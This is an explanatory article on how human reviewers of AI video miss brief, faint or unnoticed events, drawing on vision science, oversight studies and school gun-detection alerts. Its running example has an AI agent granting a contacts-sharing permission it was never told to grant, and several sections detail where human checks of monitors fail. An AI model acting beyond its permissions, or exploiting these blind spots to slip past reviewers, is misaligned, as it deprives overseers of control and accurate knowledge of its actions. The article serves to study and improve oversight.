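# Perceptual gaps between human reviewers and the AI models they oversee

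## What is the perceptual gap, and why does it matter for oversight?

A perceptual gap is a difference between what an AI model registers in an input and what its reviewer perceives in the same input. A reviewer is a person who labels, compares, approves or audits what a model receives, produces or does. Developers train models on reviewers' judgements, and companies send alarms and risky actions to reviewers to check. Both practices assume that the reviewer can see what the model responded to. This assumption can fail with video, because the footage keeps moving while the reviewer watches, whereas a model can work from the stored frames one at a time.

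Suppose an AI agent finishes a task on someone's computer, and a second model, the monitor, checks a ten-second recording of the screen. The monitor receives all 300 frames, 30 for each second. In frame 137, a small window appears with a request to share the user's contacts. The agent clicks "Allow", and the window is gone by frame 138. The monitor reports that the agent granted a permission nobody had told it to grant. A human reviewer then plays the recording once at normal speed and sees an ordinary desktop, with perhaps a flicker in the middle. She may reject the report as a hallucination or approve it because the monitor is usually right, but neither decision is evidence of whether the window appeared.

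Each of those still pictures is a frame, and the number of frames per second is the frame rate. At 30 frames per second, a frame lasts about 33 milliseconds, which can be too short for a viewer to make out one picture between others. The display refresh rate is the number of times per second the screen redraws its image, commonly 60. At normal speed, a 60-hertz screen draws each frame of the recording twice. At double speed, it draws each frame once, for about 17 milliseconds. At four times normal speed, the recording plays at 120 frames per second but the screen can draw only 60, so at least half the frames never appear.

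The speed that matters for the reviewer is therefore the review speed, the rate at which she actually watches the footage, and it is often raised to save money. *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (2017) played every clip to its paid annotators at double speed by default and let them go up to four times normal speed. The median annotator switched back to normal speed.

### What the judgement is for

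Some reviewers' judgements are used to train models. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained experts criticised a model's descriptions of video clips, and their criticisms were then used to train models. The trained models' performance depended directly on the quality of the criticism, including the share of errors it caught. Cen and colleagues also found that both people and models struggle with subtle details, such as a slight handheld shake that makes a camera non-static. A reviewer who misses the shake will accept "the camera is static" as correct, and training then reinforces the mistake. In the permission window example, a rejection would train the monitor to stop reporting something it had found.

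Other judgements approve or stop an action. On October 20, 2025, Omnilert's software, which searches school camera footage for guns, raised an alert about a student holding a bag of chips at Kenwood High School in Maryland. According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., three officials reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06, the principal reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. Police drew their guns on the student. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff had reviewed the alert first and passed it on. Two sets of reviewers therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same alert within minutes.

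The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal had opened the video, paused it and enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only afterwards. State investigators concluded that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand as well as to the bag. Nothing published about the case suggests that a frame was lost, and the most serious failure was in messaging. But the principal also looked closely at the image without learning what in it had triggered the software. If movement was part of the trigger, it would have been hard to see in a paused image.

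In an audit after the event, an auditor who overlooks the permission window records that the agent kept to its instructions, and nobody has a reason to reopen the file. Agreement between the auditor and the model offers little reassurance, because they can reach the same verdict from different evidence. *Verus-Insight* (2026), which presents a model for spotting AI-generated video, describes a fake video in which annotators had marked a half-second where a wooden plank rises from the ground by itself. The model correctly called the video fake, so an audit that compared only the verdicts would have found no fault, but the model had checked a chicken's anatomy and the shape of a barn and never examined the plank.

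Sensitivity and false alarms measure these failures separately. Sensitivity is the share of events present that a reviewer or system detects. A false alarm is a report of an event that is not there. If 20 of 1,000 clips contain a forbidden action, a reviewer who reports 12 of the 20 and wrongly reports 10 of the 980 clean clips is right on 982 clips but has a sensitivity of only 60%. Overall accuracy can therefore be high despite many missed events when the event is rare, as it often is in practice. Matthews recounts that state investigators found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to Baltimore County's schools required a call to the police.

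The perceptual gap first lowers the reviewer's sensitivity, and it can also make the model's score inaccurate. When the monitor correctly reports the permission window but the reviewer has not seen it, the organisation records a false alarm.

### Brief, faint and unnoticed features

Reviewers lose things in a video for different reasons, and a cure for one kind of loss may do nothing for another.

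A **brief feature** is visible on a paused frame, but reviewers miss it at review speed. The permission window is one example, and so is a playing card in a riffled deck, which no one can identify until the cards stop. Reviewers can catch brief features by slowing playback or by frame-stepping, which means inspecting the video one still at a time. Both methods are slow unless the reviewer has some indication of where to stop, since ten minutes of footage at 30 frames per second contain 18,000 frames.

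A **faint feature** is too weak, fine or spread out for a person to see even on a paused frame. For example, a face reddens with each heartbeat too slightly for people to notice, but software can estimate a pulse from ordinary video. *Reading Race* (2021) showed that standard deep-learning models can identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, even cropped and degraded ones, which clinical experts cannot do. If such a model used that information to misclassify Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images could not tell.

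Faint features also distort how people grade a model's explanations. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) detects AI-generated video and explains its verdicts in words. In its evaluation, five annotators scored its explanations for twenty fake videos that it had correctly identified. They gave low scores mainly when an explanation stressed fine texture flaws that they could hardly perceive. Those explanations may have been accurate or made up, and the annotators could not have told which, even by looking longer. Checking a claim about a faint feature requires an instrument that measures or magnifies the feature, or a change to the model's input that removes it.

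An **unnoticed feature** is one the eye can resolve at review speed but the reviewer misses. For example, a wine glass in a film is full in one shot and half empty in the next, and most of the audience doesn't notice until someone points it out. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked viewers' eyes and found that people who failed to recognise a clip of three balls as AI-generated had looked more at areas outside the anomaly. Looking elsewhere may have caused the miss, or people who already believed the clip was real may have let their eyes wander. Either way, slow motion alone would give such a viewer more time to look in the wrong place. She needs direction from a marker on the picture, a narrower question, or a colleague who looks independently.

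Review speed can determine whether a defect is too brief to see or merely goes unnoticed, but it doesn't change how faint a feature is. A defect that stays on screen for 200 milliseconds at normal speed lasts only 50 milliseconds at four times that speed, and a reviewer who could have caught it by paying attention may no longer be able to.

### What models miss

Models also miss things that people see at once, and some of the starkest examples come from video. In *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) built 451 videos in which every frame looks like random noise. A word or an object appears only in motion, because the specks inside its outline drift one way and the specks outside drift the other. People recognised the content 98% of the time, while every model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored zero. Those models are now old, but the videos also show how a reviewer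 could miss something. The content vanishes when the video is paused, so a person who only stepped through frames wouldn't see it either.

Less artificial tests give similar results. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) used everyday footage with inserted anomalies, such as reversed motion and shuffled frames. People caught 97% of the temporal anomalies and 93% of the spatial ones, while the models did well on the spatial ones but poorly on the temporal ones. On the benchmark *Watch, Don't Glance* (November 2026), models correctly answered only 41.5% of the questions about counting flashes.

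This is partly because many models receive only some of the frames. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) gives the rate as about one frame per second for Gemini 3.6 Flash in its tests and two for a large Qwen model. At one frame per second, a monitor would have had roughly a one-in-thirty chance of receiving the frame with the permission window. The monitor in the example received all 300 frames, more than many models would.

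A model's misses are especially hard to correct when reviewers see only what the model flags. Matthews reports that a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to detect the gunman's weapon before he fired. No court has established this, but if it is true, the reviewers had no alert to check.

In *People and AI See Things Differently*, Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman (2018) treated the two directions as one problem. They called the mismatch a fundamental cause of failure in human checking of AI, where the person overlooks a machine error, sees an error that is not there, or runs out of time to correct one. They also saw promise in the mismatch, because if people and machines make different errors, a team can do better than either alone. They cite a simulated partnership in breast cancer diagnosis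 that cut human error by as much as 85%, provided the team always knew whose answer to follow. But a reviewer who cannot see the feature behind the model's answer has little basis for making that choice. They therefore wanted systems to present their evidence in a form that both people and machines can perceive, such as a heatmap laid over the slide that the pathologist is already examining.

### What evidence exists

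No published experiment appears to test the central claim directly. Such an experiment would give reviewers a model's verdict on a video, place the decisive feature in frames that pass too quickly to see, and count the wrong approvals and rejections. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds "significant empirical gaps" in research on human oversight of AI more broadly, where most work is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks.

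The closest study to a direct test comes from advertising. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked 15-second AI-generated product ads against catalogue photographs. With the findings of AI judges on screen, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. When two reviewers checked the same 60 ads with the findings hidden, they marked 26% on average. One person did both, two weeks apart, and went from 57% with the findings to 19% without them. Reviewers could replay any scene as often as they liked, so the experiment mostly tests what people fail to notice and reveals little about features that pass too quickly to see. It also lacks a ground truth for those ads. On a separate set of scenes with independent labels, fewer than half of the product judge's flags were correct, so reviewers may have made some of the extra marks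 because they wrongly trusted the judge.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to the permission window example. Participants watched an AI agent use websites with manipulative designs and could step in at any time. Supervision helped participants and agents avoid the manipulation more often, but participants reported missing it 66% of the time as supervisors, against 59% when they did the tasks themselves. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. These reports rely on memory, and divided attention explains them at least as well as any limit of human vision.

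Reviewers' confidence does not indicate what they have missed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran tests, inspected outputs and believed they had checked enough, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The study was about code and did not involve video.

The evidence that the perceptual gap matters therefore comes mainly from vision science, forensic practice and medical video reading. Vision science applies best to brief features, because people who review AI have the same eyes as laboratory volunteers, although laboratory images are simpler than real footage. Forensic examiners and doctors work with real recordings, and their judgments have real consequences. But they usually know what kind of event they are looking for, and they have traditionally judged the footage itself rather than a model's assessment of it.

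### Vision as a fast channel

Some people hope, conversely, that human vision could make oversight faster. Most thinking about oversight concerns work in which people spend days or weeks on logs and experiments, but some decisions, such as whether to halt an agent mid-task, must be made in seconds or minutes. They argue that people read too slowly for such decisions but take in a picture quickly, process its parts in parallel and are good at spotting the odd one out.

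Human reviewers should see a model's activity as images. An agent could label its own steps with small icons for searching, doubt or backtracking. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, could look for signs of deception, and software could colour each word the model writes according to the result. Hundreds of agents could appear as a swarm of coloured dots, or their internal activity as a running video. One objection is that a weaker but trusted AI model could probably do anything a person can do in a few minutes, and more cheaply. Defenders of the idea would reserve human review for rare, high-stakes decisions and for areas where the weaker models are too easy to fool.

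*Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2016) showed workers a stream of images at a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw a given target, such as a dog. With the answers of five workers pooled, 97% of the reported images were correct, the same as with unhurried work. The share of target images they caught fell from 96% to 81%, and it took ten workers to restore it. When workers instead had to press a key whenever there was no dog, they caught only 31% of the target images. Fast looking worked when people could picture the target in advance, but failed when they had to notice that something was missing. Much oversight requires noticing what is missing, such as when an agent acts without asking first.

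Hurried reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the model instead of catching them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that small alterations designed to mislead image classifiers also swayed people who saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second. A person with unlimited time would still have named the object correctly.

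One advantage of a purpose-built display over raw footage is that its designer chooses how long a warning stays up and how strongly it stands out. The permission window that lasted 33 milliseconds could become a red bar that stays until somebody clears it. But the reviewer then depends on the software that triggers the warnings, because anything it fails to detect never reaches the screen.

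## How brief can an event be before a viewer cannot see it?

In the permission window example, the window was on screen for 33 milliseconds and the reviewer saw at most a flicker. Whether 33 milliseconds is too short depends on what she has to do with the image. People can see a flash that lasts one millisecond and can detect flicker at up to 60 cycles per second, according to *Between one event and two* (Akyürek and Wijnja, 2019). They need just under a tenth of a second to judge accurately how long something lasted, and they tend to perceive images that arrive within a quarter of a second as parts of a single event. The claim that "the eye sees 60 frames per second" wrongly applies the limit for noticing flicker to recognising pictures, which is a different and harder task.

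### Detecting a flash

In 1885 Adolphe-Moïse Bloch used a candle and a mechanical regulator to study how the duration of a light affects its visibility. He found that between 1.73 and 51.8 milliseconds, the light needed was roughly in inverse proportion to the duration, as Gorea (2015), in *A Refresher of the Original Bloch’s Law Paper (Bloch, July 1885)*, recounts with a full translation. Bloch's law is now usually written as

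L × T = K, for T shorter than T_c

where L is the luminance of the flash (the physical measure of its brightness), T is its duration, K is the fixed total that a viewer needs in order to see it, and T_c is the critical duration. A flash half as long must be twice as bright. Beyond the critical duration, extra time no longer helps and visibility depends on luminance alone. Pizzi, Wang and Rossetti (2016), in *Human Visual System as a Double-Slit Single Photon Interference Sensor*, give a more general form, L × Tⁿ = K, in which n is 1 when the eye adds up all the light and 0 when it adds up none.

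The critical duration varies with conditions. *Landolt C acuity follows Bloch's Law for short-duration flashes* (2026) puts it at about 30 milliseconds for the white spots of light that eye clinics use to map the visual field. Pizzi and colleagues say the eye collects light for between 10 or 15 milliseconds and 100 milliseconds, with longer times for dimmer stimuli.

Bloch's law implies that any flash, however short, is visible if it is bright enough. One frame of 30-frame-per-second video lasts about as long as the critical duration in the clinical test. At double speed the frame lasts 17 milliseconds and has to stand out about twice as strongly to be equally visible. The law covers only whether a viewer detects the light, so she may see a flash without knowing what it showed. It also describes light added to a darker surround. Pizzi and colleagues note that people easily see a flash in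 darkness but find it very hard to catch a moment of darkness in a steady beam. A reviewer is therefore more likely to notice one white frame in a dark recording than one black frame in a bright recording.

### Detecting flicker

The critical flicker frequency is the rate of flicker above which a light looks steady. It rises with brightness, and the Ferry-Porter law gives the relation as

critical flicker frequency = a log L + b

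where L is again luminance, and a and b are constants for a given set of conditions. With base-10 logarithms, making the light ten times brighter raises the critical flicker frequency by a hertz. Dimming a flickering light can therefore make it look steady. Pizzi and colleagues put the usual range at 15 to 60 hertz. Above the critical frequency, the light looks as bright as a steady light with the same average luminance, a rule known as the Talbot-Plateau law, which Ávila (2024), in *An Arduino-Powered Device for the Study of White Perception*, used to make fast red, green and blue flashes look like continuous white.

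A small increase in frequency can make visible flicker invisible. Alais, Locke and colleagues (2016), in *No attentional capture from invisible flicker*, used a projector that redrew its image 480 times a second, fast enough to produce clean flicker at high rates. A disc flickered for 58 milliseconds at one of five positions. Five rings then appeared, one of them in a different colour, and 18 participants said whether the odd ring marked the place where the disc had been. They were right 94% of the time at 48 hertz but only 56% at 60 hertz, which was not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing.

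Alais and colleagues then tested whether flicker that people cannot see still draws their attention. The same disc appeared just before a search task, at a position unrelated to the target's. When the two positions happened to match, participants found the target about 358 milliseconds faster, but only at visible flicker rates. At 60 hertz and above, the disc made no difference, and a full second of 60-hertz flicker didn't help either. Invisible 50-hertz flicker had appeared to guide attention in an earlier experiment, but Alais and colleagues suspect that the monitor produced visible artefacts. Their result gives no reason to expect that flicker a reviewer cannot see would prompt her to look more closely.

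Flicker limits rarely explain what a reviewer misses at normal speed. The fastest flicker that 30-frame-per-second video can show alternates between two images, one per frame, so its rate is 15 hertz. At double speed the rate is 30 hertz, which participants in the experiment detected almost perfectly. At four times normal speed, a 60-hertz screen that skips every second frame would show only one of the two images, so the flicker would disappear.

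### Differences between viewers

In *The speed of sight* (Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues, 2024), 88 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 looked down a dark tube at a small white light and reported whether it flickered. Their critical flicker frequencies, the rates above which the light looked steady, ranged from 34 to 61 hertz and averaged about 50. A light flickering at 50 hertz would therefore look steady to some participants and unsteady to others. Forty-nine participants took the test on three separate days, and differences between people accounted for about 80% of the variation.

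Critical flicker fusion frequency also varies with age and fatigue. Muth, Schipke and colleagues (2025), in *Critical flicker fusion frequency*, measured an average of 39 hertz in 174 recreational divers, with clearly lower values from the age of 60. *An Investigation of the Effects of Brain Fatigue on the Sustained Attention* (2022), which tested screen operators in coal mining, treats a drop of 1 to 4 hertz as a sign of mild fatigue and one of more than 8 hertz as a sign of deep fatigue.

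These figures are hard to compare because different devices give different results. Thirty young adults averaged only 27 hertz for white light on Ávila's device. In one of Muth and colleagues' tests, the average fell from about 38 hertz to 31 when light reached the diver's mask at an angle. Neither Haarlem and colleagues nor Muth and colleagues tested whether people with a high critical flicker frequency catch more brief events in video, so their results are not a good reason to choose reviewers by a flicker test.

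### The window of visibility

Visibility also depends on contrast and on how fine the pattern is. For a pattern of light and dark stripes, contrast is the difference between the highest and lowest luminance divided by their sum. A viewer's contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast she can detect. Researchers measure it at different spatial frequencies, meaning the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the visual field, and at different temporal frequencies, meaning how many times per second the pattern reverses and returns. The result is the spatiotemporal contrast sensitivity function, S. A pattern with contrast C is visible when

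C × S(spatial frequency, temporal frequency) > 1.

Andrew Watson and colleagues called the range of spatial and temporal frequencies that people can see the window of visibility. Harrison, Mullins and Etienne-Cummings (2011), in *Sensor and Display Human Factors Based Design Constraints*, put its limits at about 60 cycles per degree and just under 80 hertz for an average person. Alais and colleagues report that sensitivity already falls steeply above 20 hertz and is 100 times lower at 40 hertz than at its peak, so a viewer who needs 0.5% contrast under the best conditions needs 50% at 40 hertz.

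A single odd frame doesn't have one temporal frequency. It is a pulse, and a pulse contains many frequencies at once. For a pulse of height L and duration T, the strength at frequency f is

A(f) = L × |sin(πfT)| / (πf).

The amplitude spectrum of a single 33-millisecond frame is greatest at the lowest frequencies and first reaches zero at 30 hertz. Most of the change is therefore at frequencies the eye is sensitive to, which is why a viewer can notice one odd frame even though she cannot see 60-hertz flicker. For a frame of brightness L and duration T, the amplitude at frequencies well below 1/T is about L × T, the quantity in Bloch's law. Halving the duration halves the part of the signal that the eye can use, and doubling the brightness restores it.

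Viewers also see less detail away from the centre of gaze, where Harrison and colleagues describe spatial resolution as falling roughly in inverse proportion to distance. People rarely notice this because they keep moving their eyes to whatever they want to inspect, but a 33-millisecond frame ends before they can look directly at a detail in it.

### Flicker at hundreds of hertz

Under some conditions people see effects of flicker at rates far above the usual limit. Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015), in *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz*, projected light onto a wall for ten viewers. When the whole patch switched between bright and dark, flicker disappeared near 65 hertz, in line with the textbook limit. They then alternated an image that was bright on the left and black on the right with its reverse. Every viewer now saw artefacts above 200 hertz, and the median viewer saw them up to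 500 hertz. Blurring the edge between the two halves weakened the effect for the two viewers who tried it.

The likely cause is saccades, the eyes' rapid jumps. While the eye is still, each point on the retina receives the bright and the dark image in turn and averages them. During a saccade, successive flashes land on different points of the retina and leave a row of separate marks. Stanikunas, Bliumas and colleagues (2026), in *Perisaccadic perception of flashing stimulus*, asked 19 people to move their eyes across a flashing red light and describe the row of dashes that appeared. At 1,000 hertz, 16 of them could still report a number of dashes, and one still could at 3,500 hertz. But across all rates, people reported about 10 dashes on average, although about 104 had fallen on the retina.

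Whether a viewer sees flicker also depends on the object's shape. In *Anomalous contrast as an adaptive violation of the Talbot-Plateau law* (2026), viewers could see outline letters flicker at rates up to 250 hertz, although small solid squares had looked steady at just under 50 hertz on the same equipment.

These experiments disprove the claim that nothing above 60 or 90 hertz can affect what a person sees. But the viewers reported artefacts and dashes, so the experiments don't show that people can recognise separate pictures at such rates. Ordinary video doesn't change hundreds of times a second, so a reviewer who sees such an effect is probably seeing flicker from her screen's backlight or the room lights.

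### Temporal integration and masking

In temporal integration, the visual system merges images that arrive close together in time into one percept. This happens because the visual response to an image can outlast the image itself. In *The temporal window of individuation limits visual capacity*, Wutz and Melcher (2014) report that the response to a brief display persists for 80 to 120 milliseconds after the display appears. If a second image arrives during that period, parts of both can end up in the same percept.

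Akyürek and Wijnja measured how often viewers see two brief displays as one picture, using a grid of 25 positions. The first display filled 12 positions with small squares, and after a 10-millisecond gap the second filled another 12. Participants had to find the one position that stayed empty. Comparing the two displays from memory is extremely difficult, so a correct answer usually means that the viewer saw them as one picture. Participants found the empty position 64% of the time when the first display lasted 40 milliseconds, but only 46% of the time when it lasted 100 milliseconds.

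Showing the first image for longer makes the two images merge less. Balta and Akyürek (2024), in *The effect of object perception on event integration and segregation*, explain that persistence runs from the moment an image appears, so the longer the first image stays on the screen, the less persistence remains when the second arrives. Relative contrast had an even larger effect in Akyürek and Wijnja's experiment, where success was 71% when the first display was faint and the second strong, but 28% when the order was reversed.

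Masking is the loss of a brief image because another image comes just before it (forward masking) or just after it (backward masking). In the permission window example, both happen:

1. The ordinary desktop is on screen before frame 137. The visual response to it has not fully faded when the window appears, and the two begin to blend.
2. The viewer's visual system registers simple properties of the window, such as its brightness and edges. Working out which objects are present takes longer.
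3. After 33 milliseconds, the desktop returns. Its image blends with what remains of the window and weakens it further, which researchers call integration masking.
4. The returning desktop also takes over the slower stages of processing before they have finished with the window. This is interruption masking.

After a very brief event, a viewer may know that something changed without knowing what it was. Wutz and Melcher describe experiments in which viewers saw a pattern of random lines, to which a few Xs made of similar lines were added after a short delay. When four Xs were added, viewers could reliably detect that something had appeared with a delay of only 25 milliseconds. To count the Xs exactly, they needed a delay of about 25 milliseconds for one, 50 for two and 100 for four. Their memory of what the items were stayed poor even at the longest delays. A reviewer who reports "a flicker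 in the middle" may therefore be accurately describing everything she perceived.

Masking matters more than duration alone. Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) point out in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture* that a picture shown for 20 milliseconds is easy to see if a blank screen follows it, but much harder to see if another picture follows. In video, another picture nearly always follows.

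### The dispute over 13 milliseconds

Potter and colleagues claimed that people can grasp what a picture shows in 13 milliseconds, even when other pictures mask it. They showed sequences of six photographs for 80, 53, 27 or 13 milliseconds each, with no gaps between them. One group read a short description, such as "bear catching fish", just before each sequence, and the other group read it only afterwards. Participants then said whether a matching picture had appeared. The matching picture always had another photograph immediately before and after it.

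Both groups did better than chance at every duration, including 13 milliseconds, and a second experiment with 12 pictures gave the same result. Potter and colleagues estimate that signals need at least 50 milliseconds to travel from higher to lower visual areas and back. If people can recognise a picture shown for 13 milliseconds, a single forward pass through the visual system may be enough to recognise it.

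Viewers did better than chance but were still far from reliable. In *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection* (2019), participants who read the description afterwards detected about 60% of targets at 13 milliseconds and 73% at 80 milliseconds. When there was no target, they wrongly reported one 25% of the time on average. A reviewer with those rates would miss many real events and report many that never happened.

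Critics replied that the photographs were weak masks. Many contained smooth areas such as sky, which would leave the same part of the target uncovered. That part could persist in the viewer's visual memory for 200 to 300 milliseconds, so a picture shown for 13 milliseconds might in effect be visible for much longer. To test this, other researchers repeated the six-picture experiment with four kinds of mask and 16 participants for each. Participants again beat chance at 13 milliseconds when the masks were photographs, but not when they were overlapping coloured squares. With dense coloured lines, participants did not beat chance at 13 or 27 milliseconds, and a statistical comparison favoured no detection by about 12 to 1 at 13 milliseconds and 5 to 1 at 27. At 53 milliseconds, participants beat chance with every kind of mask.

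This is good evidence against the claim that 13 milliseconds is enough under strong masking, though it doesn't settle whether recognition needs signals to travel back. The exact threshold is also uncertain, somewhere between 27 and 53 milliseconds for a picture that dense lines cover completely. Researchers often assume a threshold near the top of that range. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), for example, treats a masked display of 50 milliseconds as roughly the threshold of conscious perception. A single frame of 30-frame-per-second video lasts about 33 milliseconds, which is within the uncertain range.

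The critics' point about smooth areas also bears on real footage. Whatever occupies the same part of the screen before and after a brief window masks it. A plain desktop background has few edges and should mask the window weakly, while a page of dense text should mask it strongly. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested screen recordings. The laboratory task was also easier than review work, because each sequence lasted less than a second, the pictures appeared in the centre of the screen, and participants knew that a question about them was coming.

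### One odd frame at 30 frames per second

How visible is the permission window, then, if the reviewer plays the recording once at normal speed and is paying attention?

She will probably notice something if the window is bright, the area behind it is dark and plain, and she is looking at that spot. To see roughly why brightness matters, suppose her visual system averages evenly over 100 milliseconds, or three frames. If the background has a luminance of 40 units and the window 100, the average is (40 + 100 + 40) / 3 = 60, a 50% increase that is easy to see. If the window is a pale grey of 46 units, the average is 42, an increase of only 5% that she could easily miss. Real eyes don't average evenly, but they reduce the contrast of a brief frame in much the same way.

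Recognising the window is harder. If the screen is blank before and after it, the reviewer has a good chance, because little interferes with her processing of the image. If the window appears between similar frames full of text and icons, she may get only an impression of movement. Reading the words "share contacts" and noticing which button the agent clicked would take longer still.

Knowing what to expect can help, but less at shorter durations. In Potter and colleagues' six-picture experiment, people who read the description in advance did substantially better than people who read it afterwards when each picture lasted 80 milliseconds, but no better at 13 milliseconds. The benefit was in between at 27 and 53 milliseconds. A reviewer who knows to look for permission windows should therefore have some advantage with a 33-millisecond frame, but less than with a longer one.

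Where she is looking may matter most. People move their eyes three or four times a second, pausing for roughly a quarter to a third of a second each time. Potter and colleagues cite an experiment in which even the fastest eye movements towards a face began about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. By then the permission window has been gone for two frames. If it opens in a corner while she is watching the centre, she has only her peripheral vision, which may register a change but cannot resolve small text.

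The frame can also coincide with an eye movement. Stanikunas and colleagues describe a drop in contrast sensitivity that begins just before a saccade and can last until 50 milliseconds after the saccade starts. With three or four saccades a second, vision can be weaker for as much as 150 to 200 milliseconds of every second. A 33-millisecond frame can fall entirely within one of these periods, so the same reviewer could miss the window on one viewing and notice it on the next.

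At double speed, the window lasts 17 milliseconds. In the calculation above, the bright window would raise the average from 40 to only 50, which is still visible as a flash. But dense lines prevented people from recognising pictures at all even at 27 milliseconds, so over a busy screen she would have little chance of knowing what had flashed.

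## Why do reviewers miss events their eyes can resolve?

Suppose the permission window had stayed on screen for half a second instead of 33 milliseconds. At normal speed that is 15 frames, enough for the reviewer to recognise the window and start reading it. She may still finish the recording sure that nothing happened, because her attention was elsewhere or had lapsed. The window is then an unnoticed feature, and the limits of flicker and masking don't explain why she missed it.

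Psychologists have identified several distinct reasons why people miss events they are able to see. Their experiments used letters, photographs, films and medical scans, not recordings of AI agents. But review work often involves the same conditions that produced the misses: events close together, sudden changes to the whole screen, focus on a narrow question, rare targets and long sessions.

### The attentional blink

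After a person notices one thing, she is briefly more likely to miss the next. Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell (1992) called this the attentional blink in *Temporary suppression of visual processing in an RSVP task*. They showed participants letters one after another in the same place. As Raymond and colleagues later described the task, all the letters were black except one, and participants had to name the white letter and then say whether a black X had followed it. Participants named the white letter accurately but often missed an X that appeared between 180 and 450 milliseconds after it. They had little trouble with an X that came immediately after the white letter or after that interval.

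When participants could ignore the white letter, they no longer missed the X. Their eyes received the same images in both cases, so processing the white letter must have caused the misses.

*Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function* reports that in typical versions of the task, people catch the first target more than 85% of the time and miss the second as much as 60% more than the first. Grassi and colleagues repeated the original experiment in 2020. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry on *Temporary suppression of visual processing in an RSVP task*, lists the outcome as mixed. The attentional blink was about as large and lasted about as long, but its timing and participants' overall accuracy differed.

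The brain seems to process a missed item to quite a late stage. *Visual attention*, a 2026 review, describes recordings of electrical brain activity in which missed items produced normal early visual responses and a normal response associated with recognising meaning. Only a later response, associated with storing the item in working memory, was weaker. One explanation is that the viewer recognises the item but cannot hold it in memory long enough to report it, although researchers still consider others.

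In a screen recording, the first target could be anything that catches the reviewer's interest. For example, she might notice an agent opening a folder of payroll files, and a fifth of a second later a permission window might appear for 200 milliseconds. It would open and close during the attentional blink. A window that stayed up for half a second would probably outlast the blink, so the blink mainly causes reviewers to miss short events that closely follow interesting ones. Such pairs may be common in agent recordings, because one questionable step often leads directly to another.

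### Change blindness

People usually notice a change because it creates movement at one spot, which draws the eye. If something disturbs the whole image at the same moment, they can look at the scene for a long time without finding the change, a failure known as change blindness.

In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated a photograph with an altered copy. Each image appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 80 milliseconds, and the cycle repeated until the participant found the change. Participants took about 5 seconds to find changes to objects that people considered central to the scene, and about 11 seconds to find changes to less important objects. Without the blank screens, they found the changes in about a second.

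A film cut can hide changes much as the blank screen does. Levin and Simons (1997), in *Failure to Detect Changes to Attended Objects in Motion Pictures*, showed ten people a short film of a conversation with nine deliberate continuity errors. Only one reported noticing any. When the viewers watched again, knowing to look for changes, they caught about two of the nine on average.

Screen recordings have their own equivalents of the cut, such as a page reload. A reload redraws the whole page at once, so a consent box that was empty before it and ticked afterwards produces no movement of its own. A reviewer could miss the change even if the box stayed ticked for the rest of the recording. Slower playback would give her more time to look, but she would still have to remember that the box had been empty to notice the change.

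### Inattentional blindness

In inattentional blindness, a person misses something plainly visible because she is busy with another task. The best-known demonstration is a 1999 film by Simons and Chabris. About half of the viewers who were counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung CT scans. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices, and the radiologist scrolls through it much as a reviewer steps through frames. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five slices. Twenty radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. None of the 25 untrained volunteers who did the same task noticed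 it.

The radiologists chose their own scrolling speed and could go back, so time was not the problem. But a gorilla has no medical meaning, so a doctor who filters it out may be searching efficiently. *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (Williams et al., 2021) answered this objection by using a scan that contained a real breast mass. 66% of radiologists missed the mass when asked to look for lung nodules, compared with only 3% when asked to report any abnormality.

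This is a problem for review protocols, because a narrow question helps a reviewer find the thing it names but makes her worse at finding everything else. A reviewer asked "Did the agent book the right flight?" may look straight at the permission window and not report it. Any radiologist would also recognise the mass as important, whereas unwanted behaviour by an AI agent may not look like anything the reviewer has seen before.

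### Rare targets

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, though the pictures were equally hard. After hundreds of pictures without a tool, the volunteers gave up each search sooner and needed more evidence before they said a tool was there.

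The effect also appears among experts in their normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added breast X-rays with known results to the ordinary workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same images in a test where half the cases were cancers.

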